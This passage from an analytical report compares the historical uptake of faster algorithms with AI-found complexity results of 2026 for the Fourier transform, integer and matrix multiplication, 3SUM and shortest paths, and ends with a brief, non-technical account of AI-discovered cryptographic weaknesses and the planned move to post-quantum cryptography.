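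Around half of the families hardly improved, while the 14% that improved most gained more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one. Sherry and Thompson also compared each family's average yearly improvement with that of computer processors from 1978 to 2017. The result depends strongly on the size of the problem:

| Input size | Families that matched or beat hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
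|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved as fast as hardware only when the input had about a trillion items. Hardware improved steadily, while algorithms improved in large, rare jumps. If the best method for a problem took about n² steps on n items, the chance that a method taking about n steps would be found in an average year was 0.5%.

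Constant factors did not grow systematically in the 65% of families that Sherry and Thompson could check, and they fell by 28% on average in families that went from exponential to polynomial time. The other findings don't depend much on how one groups the algorithms. Their earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, used 128 families and found that 13% had improved dramatically and that 45% had improved faster than hardware for problems with a billion items.

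However, these figures count an algorithm as soon as it lowers the worst-case growth rate, even if nobody ever programs it, so they describe theorems rather than the software people run.

Among the 22 methods above, those that count as improvements under Sherry and Thompson's rule are often not the ones that were deployed. All six unused methods except AlphaTensor's schemes would count. About ten of the 16 deployed methods would not, because they are approximate, carry a small risk of error, save only a constant factor or solve a different kind of problem. Van Hoeij's factoring method wouldn't count either, because its proven bound is no better than the one from 1982. The thousands-fold speedup of simplex programs also wouldn't count, because their worst case is still exponential.

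Neil Thompson says in an MIT news article, *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), that the study shows "how many more tasks could be done using the same amount of computing power". This is true only if someone programs the new method and it runs as well as its step count suggests.

Tests of actual programs come closer to measuring uptake. Besides the solver study, Erdil and Besiroglu cite work on programs that solve true-or-false logic puzzles, which found that two decades of better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware. In computer chess, hardware mattered about twice as much as software. But researchers tend to run such tests in fields with active competitions and old programs that still work, which may not be typical.

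### Approximate answers

Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, which might have been a serious omission, since users often accept an answer that is nearly right. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined these methods for an expanded list of 118 problems. It collected 332 approximate algorithms with a proven running time and a proven limit on the error, but they covered only 28 of the problems.

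Accepting some error gave about 20% of the problems a significantly better growth rate. When Li and colleagues calculated speedups for particular input sizes and error limits, 85% to 90% of the problems had no noticeable speedup, and most of the others gained either enormously or hardly at all. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, gained enormously. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

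Including approximation therefore changes the results for a minority of problems, but it does not reveal many speedups that the earlier study missed. Neither study accounts for constant factors or records who uses the methods.

Many problems show no progress partly because the best possible growth rate is already known. Li and colleagues put the share of such problems at around half, and Rome and colleagues put it at 64%, although both cite the same group's research. Faster programs for these problems have to come from smaller constant factors, better use of hardware, approximation or a change in the problem.

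### From mathematics papers to patents

Patents give another large sample, one closer to commercial use. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes a study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked nearly 5 million US patents to 32 million research articles through their citations. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from the patent, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on.

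Among papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent. Patent applications that cited a paper directly came about six years after it on average, and indirect links usually formed within 20 years. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, but they had substantial indirect links.

That fits the cases above, in which mathematics often reached users through somebody else's engineering paper. But a chain of citations is weak evidence of use, because authors cite papers for background as well as for methods, and a chain several steps long can connect work with little in common. The six-year average also leaves out papers that no patent cited, and the study ends in 2015, so it excludes links that formed later.

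A patent also doesn't show that a method was deployed. AT&T patented the reshaping step in Karmarkar's method, but its product used a simpler method from 1967. The FFT was deliberately put in the public domain, and it had more users than almost anything else in the table.

### Why a dozen cases do not give a probability

The table leans towards methods that became famous through wide use, and companies rarely announce that they tried a new method and gave up. The share that reached users, 16 out of 22, mostly reflects which methods historians and companies wrote about, so readers can't use it to estimate the odds that a new theorem will reach users.

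The rows are not independent, either. Several come from the same field, and Strassen worked on three of the methods: his matrix multiplication algorithm, Schönhage–Strassen multiplication and one of the randomized primality tests. That leaves only about a dozen separate histories. Even if those were a random sample and half had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 21% to 79%.

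Testing many features on so few cases also produces false patterns. A feature that has nothing to do with uptake, and has a 50% chance of matching each outcome, will still match at least nine outcomes out of 12 about 7% of the time. With nine such features, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will do that well. The grading is not blind either, because anyone who decides today whether the simplex method was "good enough" in 1984 already knows what happened next.

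Some of the dates depend on how an invention is defined. For example, dating the FFT from Gauss's work in 1805 would raise the longest possible lag to general adoption from 16 years to 174. Margaret Wright says that barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s for problems with nonlinear constraints. If those count as the same invention, interior-point methods were first deployed about 20 years before Karmarkar's paper.

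The waits in the last six rows also haven't ended yet. A table made in 1990 would have listed LDPC codes as unused after 30 years, and probably Winograd's convolutions as unused after ten. Unlike the four methods that clearly offer users no gain, LDPC codes had a known benefit for anyone who could build the decoder, because Gallager's simulations in the early 1960s had shown that they came close to Shannon's limit.

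## The AI-generated theorems of 2026 against the record

In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods with lower growth rates for five problems that theorists had studied for decades. Three of the five appear earlier in this report: the Fourier transform, large-integer multiplication and matrix multiplication.

| Problem | Steps needed | Found by | Date in 2026 | Formal proof |
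|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n samples | About n·√(log n), and no fewer | OpenAI | Published 24 November | Yes |
| Multiplying two n-bit numbers | At most about n·(log n)^(1 − 2⁻¹⁸²) | OpenAI | Written 23 September, published 6 October | None known on 20 October |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | About n^(9/4), and no fewer | OpenAI | Method written 2 October, lower limit published 24 November | Yes, for programs without division |
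| 3SUM with n numbers | At most about n^1.9992 | Anthropic | Published 5 October | Yes |
| All-pairs shortest paths with n junctions | At most about n^2.9995 | Anthropic | Published 5 October | Yes |

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two junctions in a network of n junctions. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and decades of work had not lowered either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that Anthropic's model Claude discovered the new algorithm. They then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

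An unreleased OpenAI model produced the company's October papers, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website. Those papers included a first, much smaller improvement to the Fourier transform. The November papers added proofs that no method can beat the growth rates in the table, apart from tiny extra powers. Many theorists had expected the matrix exponent to be 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was less surprised by the value than by the fact that it could be proved, because he had never expected any lower limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

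Outsiders have rebuilt both of the November formal proofs. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Fourier proof within a day, in a build that took about four hours. As a test, Ikesan put a wrong exponent in the statement, and the checker rejected it. By 5 December, the website Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the matrix proof and run it through two independent checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

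The integer result had less support in October. Harvey, whose 2021 method it builds on, called it plausible on 20 October but had not checked most of the details. He knew of no formal proof but expected one fairly soon. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs could have problems, and that month it withdrew three geometry papers because of a sign error.

### What counts as a step

The five results do not all count the same thing:

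- For the Fourier transform, a step adds two available values after multiplying each by a fixed weight. The weights can be any numbers.
- For integer multiplication, a step handles single bits, either on a simple theoretical machine that reads and writes tapes or in a circuit of logic gates.
- For matrices, a step adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers, however many digits they have.
- For 3SUM and shortest paths, a step is a basic operation on a number with about log n bits, as in an ordinary processor.

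Only the tape machine's count includes the steps needed to reach its data. The other counts omit the time a real computer takes to fetch numbers from memory, and that time is the main reason Strassen's matrix method gains so little in practice.

The free choice of weights is a further problem for the Fourier transform. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the calculation needs on the order of n log n steps if no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value. Any method whose step count grows more slowly must therefore use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors.

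A formal proof establishes that the number of steps grows as claimed, but not how long a program would take to run or how accurate its answers would be.

### What the bounds would save if constant factors were equal

Nobody has published measured running times for these methods. We can still calculate what each growth rate would save if we make the generous assumption that the old and new methods have the same constant factor.

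| Problem | Example size | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | 1 million samples | n log n | 4 to 5 times fewer steps |
| Integer multiplication | 1 billion bits | n log n | About 5 parts in 10⁵⁵ |
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 rows | n³ | 512 times fewer steps |
| 3SUM | 1 billion numbers | n² | 1.6% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 10,000 junctions | n³ | 0.5% |

The Fourier figure comes from *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026). For a million samples, log₂n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so replacing the logarithm with its square root divides the step count by about 4.5. OpenAI's first Fourier bound, from October, had an exponent of 1 − 10⁻¹³ on the logarithm and would have saved about three steps in ten trillion at the same size.

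The textbook method for 3SUM takes 10¹⁸ steps on a billion numbers, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The new bound would cut that by about six months, or 1.6%. Earlier methods already save factors related to log n, and log₂n is 30 at this size, so even one such factor would save far more. For shortest paths between 10,000 junctions, the new bound would save about five seconds out of 17 minutes.

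These two exponents are upper limits, and lower ones may follow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams already have 1.998 and 2.998, which are slightly lower, for randomised methods that also work on numbers with fractional parts. An exponent of 1.998 would save 4% at a billion numbers.

Matrix multiplication is different because its exponent fell a long way. Before constant factors are counted, an exponent of 9/4 would mean about 100 times fewer steps for matrices with 4,096 rows, even compared with Strassen's method applied all the way down to single numbers. The constant factor removes that whole gain. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for the new exponent, but Pass calls it "galactic" and its constants "enormous".

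The lower limit on matrix multiplication also leaves room for large speedups. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. (The formal proof covers the exponent but not this formula.) For 4,096 rows that is about 67 million, while the schoolbook method uses 69 billion. The theorem therefore allows for a practical method that uses up to a thousand times fewer multiplications than the schoolbook one, if such a method can be found.

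### How the new methods compare with the record

By early December, no company appeared to have announced a product based on any of the five results. That means little after only two months, but the results mostly lack the features that were associated with adoption in the past.

Demand for a faster **Fourier transform** is enormous, and a library could replace its routine without asking its users to change anything. The obstacle is the existing tuned FFT libraries, which owe much of their speed to good use of memory. A new method that used memory badly could easily lose more than its factor of 4.5. OpenAI's paper gives no implementation and no explicit constants. Maier concludes that "very little changes" in practice and that MRI scanners, audio software and numerical libraries will keep using the FFT. This is about the closest anyone has come to publishing a forecast of uptake, and it gives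 no date.

For **integer multiplication**, the GMP library's developers could also adopt the new method by themselves, but they would gain nothing. In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains why the gain is so small. Like the 2021 method, the new one arranges the digits in a many-dimensional array whose side lengths are different primes. It then works along all the dimensions at once, which saves a little work only if there are many dimensions and a huge number of similar calculations to do together. An array with a billion entries can have at most nine dimensions, because the first ten primes multiply to more than six billion. Buterin thinks most, but not all, recent AI-found algorithms are galactic.

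Harvey, judging the same result as a theorist, calls it a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement". A factor of log log n separated the 1971 method from n log n, and any fixed power of log n, even the power 2⁻¹⁸², eventually grows larger than that factor. By that standard, the new saving is far greater than everything he and others had achieved since 1971. He and Buterin do not really disagree, because the power of log n only becomes larger for numbers too big for any computer to ever hold.

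Companies spend more on **matrix multiplication** than on any other calculation in this report. But even Strassen's method, which has a small constant factor, gains little speed on the chips they buy for it.

It is hard to find a user with a bottleneck that the new methods for **3SUM and shortest paths** would relieve. 3SUM matters mainly because many problems in geometry are at least as hard. Road maps have few links per junction, so running Dijkstra's method from every junction takes about n² log n steps, already far fewer than n^2.9995. The clearest candidate for a practical benefit is tree edit distance, which measures how different two branching structures are. Biologists use it to compare folded RNA molecules. Its new exponent is also 2.9995, so the gain would again be less than 1% at ordinary sizes.

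### Can impractical proofs lead to practical methods?

Past mathematical breakthroughs have led to later methods. The ellipsoid method encouraged the search that led to Karmarkar's method, and the 1982 method for factoring polynomials led to van Hoeij's.

On 7 October, Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that OpenAI's first Fourier bound had "absolutely no practical value, for now", but that it showed that an old assumption was wrong and that further improvements might follow. Forty-eight days later, OpenAI reduced the exponent on the logarithm from almost 1 to 1/2.

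How much further each result can improve depends on whether there is a lower limit. For the Fourier transform, the November proof rules out a better growth rate if operations are counted the same way, so further progress has to come from constants, accuracy and memory use. The same is true of matrices, although the theoretical saving there is much larger. For 3SUM and shortest paths, nobody has proved a lower limit that applies to the new kind of method, and researchers improved the results within days.

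Those two methods are also getting simpler. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) replaces the difficult core of the 3SUM algorithm with an easier one, which looks for sums that involve no carrying. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 2 is 010. No column contains two ones, so the sum, 111, has a one wherever either number does. A known technique finds such pairs quickly. Most pairs involve carrying, so the algorithm randomly scrambles the numbers in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until any true match has probably appeared in carry-free form.

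The full method takes about five pages to explain and does not need matrix multiplication or even the FFT. Chan and colleagues also used it to speed up the versions of the problem that ask for five, seven or any larger odd number of values that add up to a target. They do not report running times, and a short explanation does not guarantee a fast program. But a programmer could try this method, unlike the 9/4 algorithm.

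Ben Recht, a computer scientist, objects to the whole way of measuring progress. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) goes back to 1965, when Jack Edmonds wanted to show that his method for a matching problem was efficient. Edmonds noted that the dictionary defined "efficient" as "adequate in operation or performance", and he called his method "good". Recht thinks complexity theory is probably the best example of a field that solved the puzzles its models created and forgot the original problem.

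The record supports part of that criticism. All four methods that clearly gave users no benefit were celebrated for their growth rates. But growth rates have sometimes led engineers to useful methods, as when Karmarkar's bound revived interest in barrier methods.

### Which stages AI can shorten

AI has shortened the time it takes to find theorems. Between 1990 and August 2026, theorists lowered the matrix exponent by about 0.004. OpenAI's model then lowered it by another 0.121, about 28 times as much, in a paper dated 2 October.

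The next stages also went quickly, and people did much of the work. OpenAI's October proof showed that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, but did not construct them. Amir Shpilka published an explicit algorithm 25 days after the date on that paper, in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), and Pass published his own three days later. Pass's algorithm repeats one fixed recipe on smaller and smaller blocks, as Strassen's does, and uses only whole-number arithmetic.

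With the help of many AI agents, Karingula and Lovett simplified the explanation of the core routine in the 3SUM and shortest-paths results, cutting it from about 18 pages to 7. Chan and colleagues' shorter approach to 3SUM appeared six weeks after the original paper.

AI can also help people use mathematics they don't fully understand. Harvey is one of the few people who know the 2021 multiplication method in detail, and after two weeks of hard work he had understood only a small part of the new paper. Anthropic's Claude Fable could answer detailed questions about it after a few minutes. If models can also turn such papers into working programs, engineers will not have to wait for a readable account. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already writes and tests code automatically, although it starts from a working program rather than a theorem.

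The table compares these stages with delays in the historical cases.

| What was missing | Example | Delay | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practical version of a known idea | Factoring polynomials with LLL | 19 years | Yes |
| Somebody who noticed old work | LDPC codes | About 15 years | Yes |
| A first program | Compressed sensing on MRI data | 2 years | Yes |
| Fast enough chips | LDPC codes | About 20 years | Only slightly |
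| Hospital testing | Compressed sensing at Siemens | 5 years | Only slightly |
| The next standard | LDPC codes in mobile networks | About 10 years | Probably not |
| A use for the method | Winograd's convolutions | About 35 years | Not directly |

AI may make the most difference in the second row. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which in turn uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar modifications with other identities and failed. Theorists had also already worked out how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem that the new algorithm solves. They did this to argue that the problem was hard, but the same conversions turn a fast method for solving it into fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

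Chan and colleagues found that a 2010 paper had described the simpler version's central trick for a different purpose, and that Jesper Nederlof had circulated some similar ideas in an unpublished note in 2022. The 1942 article on the Fourier transform and Michael Tanner's 1981 paper on LDPC decoders were similarly neglected. In each case, the pieces were available but nobody had put them together. A system that can search the whole literature and try thousands of combinations should be good at finding such cases, including ones with more practical value than 3SUM.

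The delays in the lower rows of the table limit how much AI can speed up deployment. If AI had removed the two years before the first working implementation of compressed sensing, patients would still have waited more than ten years for a cleared MRI product. AI can help design a chip, but a factory still has to make it and customers have to replace their old equipment. Companies that write mobile standards could test proposals faster with AI, but they would still have to agree.

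### The cryptographic announcements

As with knapsack encryption, people can react to a weakness before anyone has a practical attack. The companies have released few details, so what follows relies only on their official statements.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results that its researchers had obtained with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Anthropic described both as substantial research advances that did not affect any system in use.

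The second announcement was more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics.

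Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. If they keep to that plan, the lag from the public statement to the completed move will be under seven months. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check the findings or calculate the lag from discovery. The US government had referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December, and it wants everyone to speed up the same move.

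A short lag is possible here for three reasons. The replacement standards have existed since August 2024, so nobody has to wait for a committee to choose a method. Anthropic and OpenAI control their own systems. Users have to trust the new method more than the old one, but it can be slower as long as it is fast enough, because the companies are not switching to save computing time.

Other organisations may take longer, because a secure connection can use a new method only if both ends support it. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to make these changes, and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. In the meantime, they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
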